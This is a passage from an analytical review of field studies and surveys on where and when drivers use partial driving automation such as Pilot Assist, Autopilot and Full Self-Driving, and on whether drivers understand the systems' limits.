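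The Virginia Tech drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a quarter of them below 40 mph, where the steering features were generally unavailable. Above 40 mph, they had both steering and speed control on for 43 percent of the distance, one of the two for 31 percent, and neither for 26 percent. They used the two together much more than the S90 drivers used Pilot Assist, but the studies are not directly comparable, because the Virginia Tech drivers all had long commutes and the 43 percent excludes driving below 40 mph.

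To compare kinds of road, the researchers took roughly equal numbers of 15-second clips with both features on (1,295), one on (1,083) and neither on (1,052). They included clips with one or both features off only if the car was traveling above 40 mph and a reviewer could see lane markings, because the driver probably could have switched both on in those conditions. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate the odds of a higher level of use on each kind of road, allowing for traffic and weather.

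| Kind of road | Odds of a higher level of use, relative to business and industrial roads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate, controlled access | 2.14 | 1.66 to 2.76 |
| Interstate, uncontrolled access | 1.45 | 1.03 to 2.05 |

The second category's name is odd because interstates always have controlled access. The category presumably covers divided highways with some crossings or traffic lights, which would make it the study's closest match to a fast arterial.

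Odds ratios tend to look larger than the differences in use behind them. If drivers had both features on 30 percent of the time on business and industrial roads, a figure invented for illustration, the model would imply about 38 percent on the uncontrolled roads and 48 percent on the controlled-access ones. The clips can't show the real rates because the researchers chose similar numbers with and without automation.

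Drivers preferred the roads the systems were meant for, even when the systems were probably available elsewhere. Rau and colleagues conclude that in most cases people drove in line with the manufacturers' intended use. That seems fair for the average driver, but the preference was moderate, and the comparison leaves out slower city streets. Another result complicates this conclusion: the odds of use on one-way roads were a quarter of those on two-way roads, perhaps because the one-way group included ramps.

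Drivers can also switch newer systems on in places where they perform badly. UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurance industry, tested three electric cars on a 232 km route around Lake Constance, two-thirds of it on rural roads. UDV's *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads* (2025) reports that drivers could activate the systems on every section with adequate lane markings. In about 24 hours of driving, they logged 262 occasions when they had to intervene, the system failed or the car behaved oddly, or about one every five minutes. On rural roads, the most common problems included drifting toward oncoming traffic or off the road in curves.

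UDV's partners planned the route to include plenty of well-marked road, so a typical rural trip might offer fewer chances to use the system. On well-marked roads, though, drivers can decide whether to switch it on, and a driver who chose not to would have had good reasons.

### Recent Volvos, and the nuisance explanation

Drivers of cars from 2024 show a similar preference for fast roads. *Advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) usage and resulting safety effects* (Renberg and Wendel, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, analyzed trips by 881 company cars that Volvo employees and their families drive, mainly around Gothenburg. Drivers used Pilot Assist for 12.6 percent of the 1.06 million km in the sample and adaptive cruise control alone for 15.3 percent.

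The recordings had no location data, so Renberg and Wendel inferred the kind of road from speed limits and from codes in the car's map. They counted roads with limits of 100 to 120 km/h (about 62 to 75 mph) as highways, and roads with limits of 70 to 90 km/h as expressways or rural roads, depending mainly on their importance in the network. They put everything else, including city streets, in an "unknown" group. Drivers used Pilot Assist most on highways, less on rural roads and very little on roads in the unknown group.

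These categories do not isolate arterials. A single-carriageway main road with an 80 km/h limit and frequent junctions could count as an expressway, and so could a section of motorway with a reduced limit. The totals, which do not depend on the categories, show that people used Pilot Assist on the faster parts of their trips. They drove 134,380 km in 1,589 hours with it on, an average of 85 km/h (53 mph), compared with 52 km/h (32 mph) for all driving in the sample.

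The thesis shows that drivers hardly used Volvo's adaptive cruise control in the unknown group either, even though it can start at 15 km/h and does not need lane markings. Missing lane markings could explain the low use of Pilot Assist on city streets, but not that of adaptive cruise control, which drivers evidently chose not to use.

Drivers may have had reasons other than the system's limits for choosing where to use it. Renberg and Wendel cite an earlier survey in which drivers said they found Pilot Assist inconvenient in town, where frequent braking forced them to keep switching it off and on, and preferred it on open roads and highways. A driver who avoids the system in town for this reason behaves like a well-calibrated driver, even without knowing how it handles crossing vehicles.

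Drivers' reasons for avoiding automation on city streets help predict how they will use better software. If they avoid it because they understand the risks, they should start using it there only as the risks fall, but if they avoid it because it is annoying, they will start as soon as it stops being annoying. A system that stops for most red lights might be pleasant to use well before it is reliable enough to need less attention.

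The Volvo results may not generalize, because employees probably know the systems better than most owners do and Swedish roads may be better marked than roads elsewhere. Some cars contributed far more driving than others, so a few enthusiasts could have raised the totals. The thesis analyzes the data by car rather than by driver because several members of a household might share a car.

### Do people behave differently in their own cars?

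The Virginia Tech drivers borrowed their cars for four weeks, which is a short time to develop habits. A new user might try the system everywhere out of curiosity, or might not yet trust it enough to use it much. The drivers also had more preparation than many buyers may get. A researcher demonstrated the features on the road, told them to keep their hands on the wheel, and gave examples of conditions that could cause trouble, such as curvy roads and faded markings. The drivers also knew cameras were filming them.

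Recruitment probably skewed the results toward freeways as well. Drivers had to travel at least 60 miles each weekday and earned more if they drove over 1,200 miles in the four weeks. The cars had toll transponders for the region's express lanes, partly so that drivers could go fast enough for the automation to work. Drivers earned nothing extra for using the automation, but the researchers had selected people who did a lot of driving suited to it.

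A separate study followed 50 people in the same region for a year in their own cars. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences* (Kim, Song and Doerzaph, 2020) cites an earlier analysis of 30 of these drivers, who had some form of automation on for about 24 percent of their driving time, and steering and speed control on together for about 12 percent. Owners evidently kept using the systems after the novelty had passed, but neither figure is broken down by road type.

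Kim and colleagues examined 235 safety-critical events, such as crashes and near-crashes, and found automation in use during 47 of them. Six of the 47, or about 12.8 percent, took place on roads other than highways. Six events are too few to estimate how much automated driving people did on those roads, and near-crashes may happen more often per mile on a busy street than on a freeway. The events do confirm that some owners used the systems outside the intended setting, in traffic demanding enough to produce a close call.

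Twelve of the 50 drivers owned Teslas. In *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) used the Tesla owners' recordings to study driving on surface streets at 20 to 55 mph. They picked out 439 half-minute segments with Level 2 automation active. Of these, 109 ended with the car going straight through an intersection and 50 ended with it turning at one.

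The 439 segments total about 3.7 hours. Drivers used Level 2 systems on such roads for at least that long, and possibly far longer, because the researchers were collecting examples for comparison and did not count every mile. The segments therefore cannot be used to calculate a usage rate. They do show that these drivers relied on the system in both senses on surface streets, since they used it there and looked away from the road more with it active than when driving the same kinds of road themselves.

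A later VTTI fleet included more ordinary cars. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024), from Safe-D, a university research center on transportation safety, covers 47 vehicles, a different set from the ten cars in the 2018 study. VTTI describes the fleet as relatively modern. On trips where drivers used Level 2 features, they had them on for an average of 7.2 minutes out of 22.8, or about 32 percent of the time. That average excludes trips without any use, so the rate across all driving must be lower.

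Most use of the systems was on motorways, which Safe-D considers consistent with their design. This figure is motorways' share of all automated driving, not the rate at which drivers used the systems there. The report's project page says excessive misuse "may not be as prevalent as initially expected", while the abstract reports some evidence of misuse and calls for a clearer definition of it.

Age, location and personal taste also seem to produce large differences in use. Antin, Klauer and colleagues, in *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, analyzed 14 drivers aged 70 to 79 who borrowed Level 2 cars for six weeks. None used the automation for more than three hours. The 120 younger drivers in the 2018 study averaged 587 miles with both features on in only four weeks, which would take nearly ten hours at 60 mph. The older group lived around Blacksburg,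 Virginia, a largely suburban and rural area, while the younger drivers were Washington commuters. Antin and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of age from that of the roads.

When drivers differ this much, a group's average may describe its individual members poorly. A group that uses automation on 20 percent of freeway miles and 11 percent of arterial miles might consist of drivers who all favor freeways a little, or of many careful drivers and a few who leave the system on everywhere. Even the S90 driver at 30 percent on arterials could be fairly selective, if that person used Pilot Assist on 80 percent of freeway miles. To judge calibration, researchers would need to report each driver's rates on both kinds of road.

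### Full Self-Driving on city streets

Most of the cars in the detailed American studies date from 2015 to 2017. The results still seem to apply reasonably well to systems that combine lane centering with adaptive cruise control, as those cars did. The 2024 Volvo data come from such a system and show the same preference for fast roads. The exact percentages are less likely to apply, because automated steering has improved and drivers have had years to get used to it.

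Data from the old fleets are a much weaker guide to where drivers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla allows it on city streets, so using it there is not misuse by the company's standard. The system also removes much of the inconvenience that discouraged Volvo drivers from using Pilot Assist in town.

Tesla's own mileage counts confirm that drivers use FSD Supervised a great deal on city streets. By February 2026, customers had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with the system, over 3 billion of them on city streets, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026), a post by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, puts the May 4 total at 10.01 billion miles, with 3.76 billion (38 percent) on city streets. By August the total was 13 billion, with 5 billion in "urban environments", according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion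 Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026).

About 1.2 billion of the 3 billion miles added between May and August, or roughly 40 percent, were driven in urban environments. That might be a slight increase, but the August figures are rounded, and an urban environment could include a freeway through a city. The totals also cover years of driving on many versions of the software.

These numbers are again shares of automated miles. Comparing usage rates also requires the mix of all the miles that the same people drive:

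city usage rate ÷ usage rate elsewhere = (automated city miles ÷ automated miles elsewhere) ÷ (all city miles ÷ all miles elsewhere)

In the May figures, the ratio of city to other driving with the system on is 3.76 ÷ 6.25, or 0.60. The same ratio for all of these owners' driving is unknown. If city streets made up 40 percent of their driving, their usage rate in the city would be about 90 percent of their rate elsewhere, so they would hardly be distinguishing between the two. If city streets made up 60 percent, the city rate would be 40 percent of the rate elsewhere, and Tesla drivers would be more selective than the S90 drivers, whose arterial rate was 55 percent of their freeway rate. Both shares are assumptions, and either is plausible.

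Tesla probably already has the data to show which kinds of road drivers use Full Self-Driving on. It advertises that its cars have fewer collisions with the system engaged than without it, and it gives a separate comparison for collisions off the highway. To calculate these collision rates, Tesla needs a count of the miles people drive without the system, on and off the highway. That count is the missing figure needed to calculate the share of miles driven with the system on each kind of road.

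## Do drivers take back control when the road, weather or light gets harder?

Even on a freeway, conditions can change a lot when traffic slows, the road bends, rain starts or a work zone narrows the lanes. Each time, the driver can leave the system on or take over. Recorded driving shows that people use partial automation less in harder conditions, but the drop is fairly small on ordinary commutes. There is very little recorded evidence about bad weather or darkness.

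### Thirty commuters in Utah

In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent cars for six to eight weeks to 30 people who had never used a Level 2 system. The drivers commuted on interstates around Salt Lake City for at least 20 minutes each way. Fourteen drove a Tesla, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac with Super Cruise.

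The researchers call their design a hybrid because it adds an experiment to a naturalistic study. On most days, drivers decided when to use the automation, though the researchers encouraged them to use it on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable. On one randomly chosen day a week, drivers had to drive without it. The researchers compared video from that day with video from a day with similar weather in the same week. This let them distinguish manual driving that drivers chose from manual driving that the study required.

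They measured driving demand by counting poor conditions: traffic that held the car below 50 mph, bad weather, construction, emergency vehicles, and other outside events that made driving harder. The full project report, by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, gives the share of time with automation on at each level of demand:

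| Driving demand | Poor conditions at the time | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 73.2% |
| Moderate | One | 70.5% |
| High | Two or more | 60.6% |

The effect is statistically clear (p < 0.001), and Cooper and colleagues conclude that drivers were discerning. But a single poor condition made almost no difference, and even with two or more, drivers had the automation on about 60 percent of the time. The averages also combine very different drivers, whose overall use ranged from 25 to 99 percent of the time, so the heaviest user can hardly have taken back control for any reason.

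Slow traffic was the most common poor condition, but it isn't obviously a bad time to use the automation. Stapel and colleagues found that use on Dutch highways peaked in stop-and-go traffic below 30 km/h (19 mph) and again above 80 km/h (50 mph). The demand scale therefore measures how hard the driving is for a person and only loosely reflects how badly the system performs. A drop in use of 3 percentage points might be about right in slow traffic, but even 13 points might be far too little in a snowy work zone. The published figures don't separate these two situations.

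The coding rules may also explain part of the drop. Under the coding guide, slowing below 50 mph in an exit lane counted as a poor condition if other cars were there, and coders treated the automation as off from the exit sign onward. Leaving the interstate could therefore be coded as taking over in traffic. Weather counted as a poor condition if it called for wipers or made the driver turn the automation off, so the weather measure is partly circular.

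Drivers fidgeted 8.8 percent of the time on days without automation, but only 4.6 percent when they chose to drive by hand on other days. This difference is separate evidence that they were selective about when to drive by hand. They seem to have taken over when the driving kept them busy, regardless of how the coders recorded the conditions.

### Curves on freeways

Hu and colleagues found a much larger drop on curves, using data from the Evoques and S90s in the IIHS and MIT field test. The sharpest freeway curves in their analysis had a radius of less than 2,292 feet (about 700 m). They compared these with straight road and with curves that had a radius of at least 3,820 feet (about 1,160 m), allowing for traffic.

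| Car and system | Change in likelihood of use on the sharpest curves |
|---|---|
| Evoque, adaptive cruise control | −71.6% |
| S90, Pilot Assist | −74.6% |
| S90, adaptive cruise control | −66.3% |

The estimates come from logistic regression, which works in odds, so "likelihood" may mean odds rather than probability. The drop is large either way. If Evoque drivers used adaptive cruise control on 40 percent of straight freeway, about their overall freeway rate, they would use it on 16 percent of the sharpest curves under the odds reading and 11 percent under the probability reading.

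A curve with a 700 m radius is not very sharp. Taking it at 70 mph on an unbanked road requires a sideways acceleration of 1.4 m/s², about a seventh of gravity. In the OpenLKA recordings of newer cars, the risk of drifting rose markedly only at a radius of about 167 m. However, Hu and colleagues' sharpest category has no lower limit on radius, so it may include some much tighter bends. The S90 also had an early version of lane centering.

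Drivers of the Evoque, which doesn't steer itself, cut back almost as much, so distrust of the steering probably isn't the main reason. Adaptive cruise control can also cause trouble on a curve, by losing track of the car ahead or holding the set speed where the driver would slow down.

According to *Curvy roads still pose challenges for driver assistance systems* (2021), the test had 39 drivers, and the researchers could not tell whether the drivers or the cars had switched the systems off. The S90's Pilot Assist keeps controlling speed when it loses the lane markings. If lost markings explained the drop in use on sharp curves, drivers should have spent more time there with adaptive cruise control alone, but they spent less. This suggests that many drivers turned everything off, or had never turned it on, though that inference depends on how the researchers classified a car whose steering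 was on standby.

Some drivers may have been getting ready to exit or merge, since sharp freeway curves are often near interchanges. Stapel and colleagues found that the drivers they studied preferred to drive manually on the links between highways.

Discomfort is another likely reason. Orlovska, Novakazi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the driving context on the usage of Automated Driver Assistance*, interviewed 12 Volvo drivers around Gothenburg. Several said the car's position on curvy roads made them uneasy, or that they feared it would not make the turn. One described switching Pilot Assist off because it didn't follow the road smoothly, then switching it on again once the road straightened. Jerky steering is a sign that a system is near its limits, so drivers who switch it off because of discomfort may be right to do so, even if they aren't thinking about those limits.

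Hu and colleagues treat the lower use on curves as a loss, and hope that better systems will encourage people to use them there. But it is a loss, or disuse, only if the systems handle these curves well. Otherwise, drivers are right to take over.

### A test drive near Berlin

Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023), in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, had 38 volunteers drive a 2016 Tesla Model S around a 24 km loop of motorway and rural road. Whenever the car showed that automation was available, drivers could hand over speed control alone or both speed and steering. The researchers recorded what drivers did on six stretches of about two minutes each, three on each kind of road, and asked them to rate the system after each stretch, while they were still on the road.

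Drivers handed over both speed and steering on 76 percent of motorway stretches and 63 percent of rural ones. They drove entirely by hand on 5 percent of motorway stretches and 13 percent of rural ones. This difference in manual driving is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a McNemar statistic of 86.81, which can't be right, because drivers drove only 6 motorway stretches and 15 rural ones entirely by hand, and with those counts the statistic cannot exceed 9.

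The ratings show which opinions went with use:

| Driver's rating of the stretch | Correlation with handing over control |
|---|---|
| The system was useful | 0.43 |
| I could trust the system | 0.25 |
| The car's offer to take over was appropriate | 0.24 |
| The car's offer seemed critical (risky) | −0.21 |
| The mental strain was high | 0.00 |

Drivers gave the ratings after each stretch, when they had already used the automation or left it off, so the results may not show that they acted on their view of the system and not on their own workload. Two minutes of trouble-free steering could make the system seem more useful. High workload might also lead some drivers to take over, while automation lowered the workload of those who left it on. Together, these two effects could produce a correlation of zero.

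The correlations are also modest. Trust accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in use, and usefulness for about 18 percent. Drivers who rated the risk higher used the system less on the motorway (−0.32), but this link was weaker and not statistically significant on rural roads (−0.14), where conditions are harder for the system.

Personality also seems to affect how much drivers use the automation. Drivers who scored higher on neuroticism used it less (−0.40), and those who liked technology used it more (0.46). Two drivers may therefore make different choices on the same road, in which case at most one of them can be relying on the automation as much as its performance justifies.

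The drivers were probably all more careful than usual, because two researchers sat in the car and had explained the system's limits before the drive.

### What recordings show about rain, snow and darkness

Researchers have published very little about how drivers use partial automation in bad weather. The Utah team rescheduled its no-automation days if the weather was bad and unlike the rest of the week, then matched the comparison days to them. This made the comparison fair but probably left less bad weather to study. The team also filmed only in daylight.

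Two other studies recorded data that could indicate bad weather but did not focus on it. Orlovska and colleagues logged heavy wiper use and fog lights in 132 Volvos from April to October 2018, a period that leaves out most of the Swedish winter. They report detailed usage results only for trip length and speed. Stapel and colleagues also recorded wipers and lights, but analyzed only speed and automation status from the car's own data. Either group could probably have calculated how often drivers used the automation in the rain.

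The Virginia Tech study is a partial exception. Russell and colleagues compared clips with and without rain or snow. Stapel and colleagues report that weather, among other things, affected use in that study, but they don't say whether drivers used the automation more or less in bad weather.

Even a clear drop in use of the system in snow would be hard to interpret, because the system might not be available. In tests that the U.S. Department of Transportation summarizes, one car could not detect the lane line with only a very small amount of snow on the ground. Orlovska and colleagues' interviewees said Pilot Assist switched between active and standby in bad weather or poor light. Rain may be a better test of drivers' judgment, because the lane lines often remain visible and drivers can still choose whether to use the system.

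The nearest evidence on darkness is time of day. Stapel and colleagues found no clear effect of time of day on automation use among their ten drivers. Safe-D found no sizeable difference between the times of day when drivers of 47 cars used Level 2 features and the times when they drove in general.

Time of day is only a rough measure of light, because the evening rush hour is dark in December and bright in June. But these results don't show that people use the systems less at night. If use doesn't drop at night, drivers' reliance doesn't match the systems' performance, because cars are much worse at recognizing a stopped vehicle in the dark.

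There is even less evidence on glare. Neither the Utah coding guide nor the Volvo team's list of weather variables has a category for low sun.

### What drivers say about bad weather

Surveys cover weather and light more directly. *Drivers' usage of driving automation systems in different contexts* (Karlsson and Novakazi, 2023) analyzed October 2018 survey answers from 549 drivers in China, Germany, Spain and the United States. All said they had a Level 1 system, defined much like adaptive cruise control, and 159 said they also had a Level 2 system.

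About 45 percent of the drivers said they never used the Level 1 system in snow or heavy rain, or on slippery roads, compared with 35 percent in the dark and under 10 percent on motorways. More drivers avoided the system in harder conditions, as they should, but more than half still used it at least sometimes on slippery roads, where makers advise against it.

Among owners of Level 2 systems, Karlsson and Novakazi report no significant difference between use in the dark and use in snow or heavy rain (p = 0.27). The p-value may be a misprint, because their test statistic (Z = −2.214) corresponds to p = 0.027, which would be significant by their own standard.

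The Level 2 answers may be unreliable anyway. Almost 60 percent of these owners said they used the system "most often" or "always" in city traffic. In Stapel and colleagues' recordings, automation was on for less than 8 percent of the time on roads with limits below 70 km/h (43 mph). The two groups were different people, but the gap is very wide. Some respondents may have misunderstood which system their car had, or counted urban motorways as city traffic.

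Drivers who said they used the Level 1 system in one difficult condition tended to say the same of others. Reported use in snow or heavy rain had a correlation of 0.77 with use in city traffic, but only 0.36 with use on motorways. Some drivers may leave the system on almost everywhere, though some respondents may simply have ticked the same box each time.

### Do drivers who leave it on watch more closely?

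A driver can also respond to harder conditions by leaving the automation on and paying more attention, which would be reasonable in light rain, for example. To detect this, researchers need to measure attention separately in easy and hard conditions, and few have done so on real roads.

Strayer and colleagues had the Utah participants drive two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, before and after the weeks of commuting, with a researcher in the car. The participants also performed a detection response task, in which a driver responds to a simple signal as quickly as possible. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of the driver's mental capacity.

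At first, the results suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving by hand. After six to eight weeks of practice, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler highway, but the researchers report no such fall on the more demanding one. Brain-wave recordings showed no decline on either highway, so the finding rests on response times alone, and a slow response can reflect stress instead of careful watching.

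If the result holds, drivers learned to relax on easy roads and stayed alert on difficult ones. Their reliance was loosely calibrated, but it fell short of the constant supervision that manufacturers require.

Warnings from the cars also changed with practice, becoming more frequent over the weeks among the Utah commuters who received any (p = 0.002). The average rose from about one every five minutes in week 1 to one every three minutes in weeks 5 and 6. It was back to one every five minutes in week 7, but by then only 17 drivers remained in the data. Cooper and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that drivers were monitoring in a more relaxed way, and say that some treated the warnings as a nuisance to silence with a light touch on the wheel.

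However, the warnings are a poor measure of attention. In every car except the Cadillac, they depended on force on the steering wheel, so a driver could watch the road constantly with a light grip and still set them off. The published figures are also grouped by week, not by driving demand, so they can't show whether people held the wheel more firmly in rain or heavy traffic.

Stapel and colleagues tracked how much drivers turned their heads from side to side on highways. Head movement did not differ between automated driving and a first month when everyone drove manually. Once the automation was available, drivers moved their heads more during manual driving than they had in that first month, possibly because they took over in situations that required more looking around, such as merging. This fits the Utah results on fidgeting, but it concerns only the drivers who took over.

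Stapel and colleagues also cite a simulator experiment in which drivers spent more time on other tasks with automation on but adjusted their attention to the traffic. Anderson and colleagues' study of Tesla owners on real roads suggests otherwise, because the drivers looked away more with automation active even on surface streets.

### Judgment, effort or a system that switched itself off

Lower use in hard conditions looks like good calibration, and some of it may be. But drivers might respond to how hard the driving feels and not to the system's weaknesses, or the system might have switched itself off. These explanations predict different things:

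| Why use falls | What recordings should show |
|---|---|
| Drivers judge the system to be weak there | They take over before anything goes wrong, and use it less wherever it is weak, even if driving feels easy |
| Drivers find the driving demanding or uncomfortable | They take over wherever driving is demanding, even if the system copes well |
| The system is unavailable or switches itself off | It goes off with no action by the driver, who may try to switch it on again |

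The best place to test the first two explanations would be where driving is easy for people but difficult for the system, such as an empty freeway at night. A driver who knows how poorly the car detects stopped vehicles in the dark should take over there or watch very closely, while a driver who decides based on how much effort driving takes would leave the system on. The time-of-day results are weak, but they fit the second driver better. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that people used the automation when driving demanded little of them and they were already at risk of fatigue.

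Drivers show signs of finer judgment in dense traffic. The BMW drivers in Stapel and colleagues' study could use the automated steering without the speed control, and they often did so on highways at 30 to 80 km/h. The researchers think these drivers disliked or distrusted the speed control in dense traffic. Dislike alone may explain this. One of the Volvo drivers in Gothenburg complained that adaptive cruise control left such a large gap that other cars kept cutting in.

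The third explanation has nothing to do with drivers' judgment. Recorded use is the product of two things:

recorded use = share of time the system is available × share of that time the driver has it on

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system is available 95 percent of the time in dry weather and 60 percent in heavy rain, and the driver uses it for 75 percent of the available time in both. Recorded use would fall from 71 to 45 percent, a bigger drop than the Utah study found, even though the driver was no more cautious in the rain.

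In the Utah study, bad weather rarely switched the systems off, so availability probably doesn't explain much of the drop there, though it could matter more elsewhere. Orlovska and colleagues describe one trip in which the driver activated Pilot Assist four times. It was active for about 46 of the 72 minutes after the first activation. They infer that the driver found conditions unsuitable for the rest of the time, but the car may have switched the system off itself on some of those occasions.

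To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know when the system was available and whether the brake, the steering wheel, a button or the car itself ended each period of use. They would also need to follow the same drivers on the same roads in good and bad conditions, and ideally ask them soon after each takeover why they took over. Much of this is feasible, since the Dutch cars already recorded the use of the pedals, steering, wipers and lights.

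To judge whether drivers' choices match each system's performance, researchers also need to know how well it performs at a given place and time, which is harder to measure. For steering, they could record lane position on the same commutes, as OpenLKA did elsewhere. There is no easy equivalent for a system's response to stopped vehicles, because a driver may go years without encountering one at freeway speed.

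## Do drivers know where the limits lie?

Drivers can use partial automation sensibly without knowing its limits. Some Volvo drivers, for example, avoided Pilot Assist in town simply because it was inconvenient there. Researchers therefore have to ask drivers what they know. Most of the answers date from 2018 to 2021, and they show a lot of misplaced confidence.

### An on-road test in the Netherlands

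In *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain of Lane Keeping* (2020), Farah, Bhusari and colleagues had 19 people drive a Tesla Model S with 2018 Autosteer software on a 55 km route near Amsterdam. Seventeen had already used a system that steers or corrects the steering. Before the drive, a safety driver explained Autosteer to the participants, using instructions based on the owner's manual.

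After each of four situations, the drivers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. They also said whether the situation was inside the operational design domain, outside it, or possibly either. The researchers compared these answers with their own reading of the manual.

| Situation | Status according to the manual | Drivers who disagreed with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| City street with no markings at the road's edge | Outside | 68.7% |
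| Passing a motorway off-ramp | Neither clearly inside nor outside | 81.2% |
| Tunnel | Inside | 12.5% |
| Curve | Inside | 6.25% |

These percentages fit 16 drivers, not 19, so each person probably counts for about 6 points. No driver got all four right.

The good results for the tunnel and the curve may not reflect much knowledge. A driver who answered "inside" every time would have been right about both and wrong about the other two, which is close to the pattern in the table. About a third of the drivers got the city street right, so not everyone answered this way.

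The off-ramp figure probably overstates the problem, because "neither" is an odd answer to expect from a driver. Still, 77 percent thought the off-ramp was inside the domain, so most of the errors were optimistic. Drivers were more clearly wrong about the city street. Most judged it suitable just after watching Autosteer drive closer to the middle of the road there. Farah and colleagues suggest that being able to switch the system on may have misled drivers.

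Average trust was 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly among the four situations (p = 0.33). This test compares the situations, although the paper presents it as a test of whether trust changed with time in the car. With so few drivers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Experience of driving a Tesla made no significant difference to trust or to how often drivers disagreed with the manual.

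Drivers can also agree with the manual without knowing exactly where the danger is. The researchers estimated the risk in each situation from how close the car came to a barrier or lane edge and how much harm hitting it would do. By that measure, the tunnel, with its concrete walls, was riskier than the off-ramp, even though Tesla approved Autosteer for tunnels.

### What regular users would leave to the car

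Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, asked many more people the simpler question of whether they ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road and, if so, in what road conditions. Their IIHS survey ran from January to November 2021 and covered 604 regular users in the United States: 200 with Super Cruise, 202 with Autopilot and 202 with ProPILOT Assist, a hands-on system from Nissan and Infiniti.

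None of the three systems can do this safely anywhere. The published figures for each condition cover only the people who answered yes, so the table below converts them into approximate shares of all users.

| Comfortable letting the car drive unwatched | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| In at least some conditions | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Free-flowing freeways | 50% | 32% | 9% |
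| Free-flowing major roads with traffic lights | 7% | 21% | 4% |
| Low-speed local roads | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Heavy stop-and-go traffic | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| Bad weather | 3% | 5% | 2% |

Many users were plainly wrong about their own role, but their confidence did vary in the right direction across road types. Among Super Cruise users, it fell from 50 percent on freeways to 7 percent on major roads with traffic lights, while among Autopilot users it fell only from 32 to 21 percent. Few people in any group mentioned bad weather, though some may not have thought of it when asked about road conditions.

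About 12 percent of Super Cruise users included low-speed local roads, where the 2021 system probably would not have run. These users may have been thinking of self-driving cars in general, or may not have known where their own system worked.

A driver can be comfortable doing something while knowing it is risky, but many drivers in the survey also said texting was safe with the system on. Sixty percent of Super Cruise users said so, compared with 2 percent who said it was safe with the system off. The figures were 32 and 3 percent for Autopilot users, and 14 and 2 percent for ProPILOT Assist users.

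It is hard to say how much of the difference between the groups comes from the systems, because the Super Cruise users were older and nearly all answered by phone, while two-thirds of the Autopilot users answered online.

### Where drivers get their ideas

Some drivers don't know which assistance systems their cars have. Harms, Bingen and Steffens (2020), in *Addressing the awareness gap*, asked 1,355 Dutch business drivers which systems they had, then checked the cars' specifications using their license plate numbers. Many drivers did not know about systems in their cars, while others reported systems their cars did not have. The study measured only whether drivers knew they had a system, although Stapel and colleagues cite it as evidence that drivers are not always aware of the systems' abilities and limits. According to *Do I have it?*, researchers have long studied drivers' understanding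 of these systems but have largely ignored the more basic question of whether drivers know they have them.

The international motoring federation FIA surveyed almost 10,000 people in six European countries. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that most users of driver assistance had received no training and relied on the car seller, the manual or trial and error.

Each of these has weaknesses. Sellers may not understand the systems well themselves. The Next Web's *ADAS tech remains a blind spot for independent car sellers* (2020) describes this problem among independent dealers. Manuals can be vague about which roads are suitable, and Ford's left out the speed above which its cruise control ignores some stationary vehicles. Trial and error works for some things. Stapel and colleagues note that a few drivers in the 2018 Virginia Tech study ignored a request to hold the wheel to see what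 the car would do. But drivers can't safely test whether a car will stop for a parked truck.

A system's name may also mislead people. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, for example, is only a driver-assistance system (The Star, *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology*, 2026). But names can't explain everything. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", yet more Super Cruise users than Autopilot users were comfortable not watching the road.

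One possible reason is that GM lets them take their hands off the wheel. A driver could reasonably think that a carmaker would not allow this unless the car could drive safely on its own. Mueller and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it. They also point out that ProPILOT Assist keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane, whereas Autopilot's steering switches off if the driver turns the wheel hard enough. Sharing the steering with the system may remind drivers that they are still driving.

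Many people also wrongly assume that government regulators have vetted these systems, according to earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite.

Drivers may not know why their system has shut off. Super Cruise and Autopilot can lock out drivers who ignore warnings to pay attention. In the IIHS survey, 44 percent of Super Cruise users and 39 percent of Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Of these, 70 percent of the Super Cruise users and 62 percent of the Autopilot users said they knew why. Some described ordinary events, such as the steering pausing because they had turned the wheel themselves.

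### Why uneventful miles teach so little

Drivers form their views of these systems quickly. Stapel and colleagues cite an on-road study by Beggiato and others (2015) in which people developed their trust in adaptive cruise control, and their understanding of it, over ten drives. Ten drives are enough to learn how the car follows traffic, but far too few to encounter a rare failure.

Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that a system fails dangerously once every 100,000 miles or once every million miles. If *p* is the chance of a failure in any one mile, and failures are independent, then

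chance of *n* miles without a failure = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of driving 10,000 miles without a failure is 90.5 percent with the more dangerous system and 99.0 percent with the safer one. A driver who has had 10,000 uneventful miles should raise their estimate of the chance that they have the safer system from 50 to only 52 percent. Covering that distance would take about 16 months at the rate the Virginia Tech commuters used steering and speed control together. Reaching 95 percent confidence in having the safer system would take about 327,000 uneventful miles.

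Even this overstates how much drivers learn, because it treats every mile as an equally good test. After a thousand miles on a clear freeway by day, a driver has learned almost nothing about how the car would respond to a stopped vehicle at night. Careful drivers also learn less than careless ones in one respect, because when they brake early for a stopped car, they don't find out whether the system would have braked.

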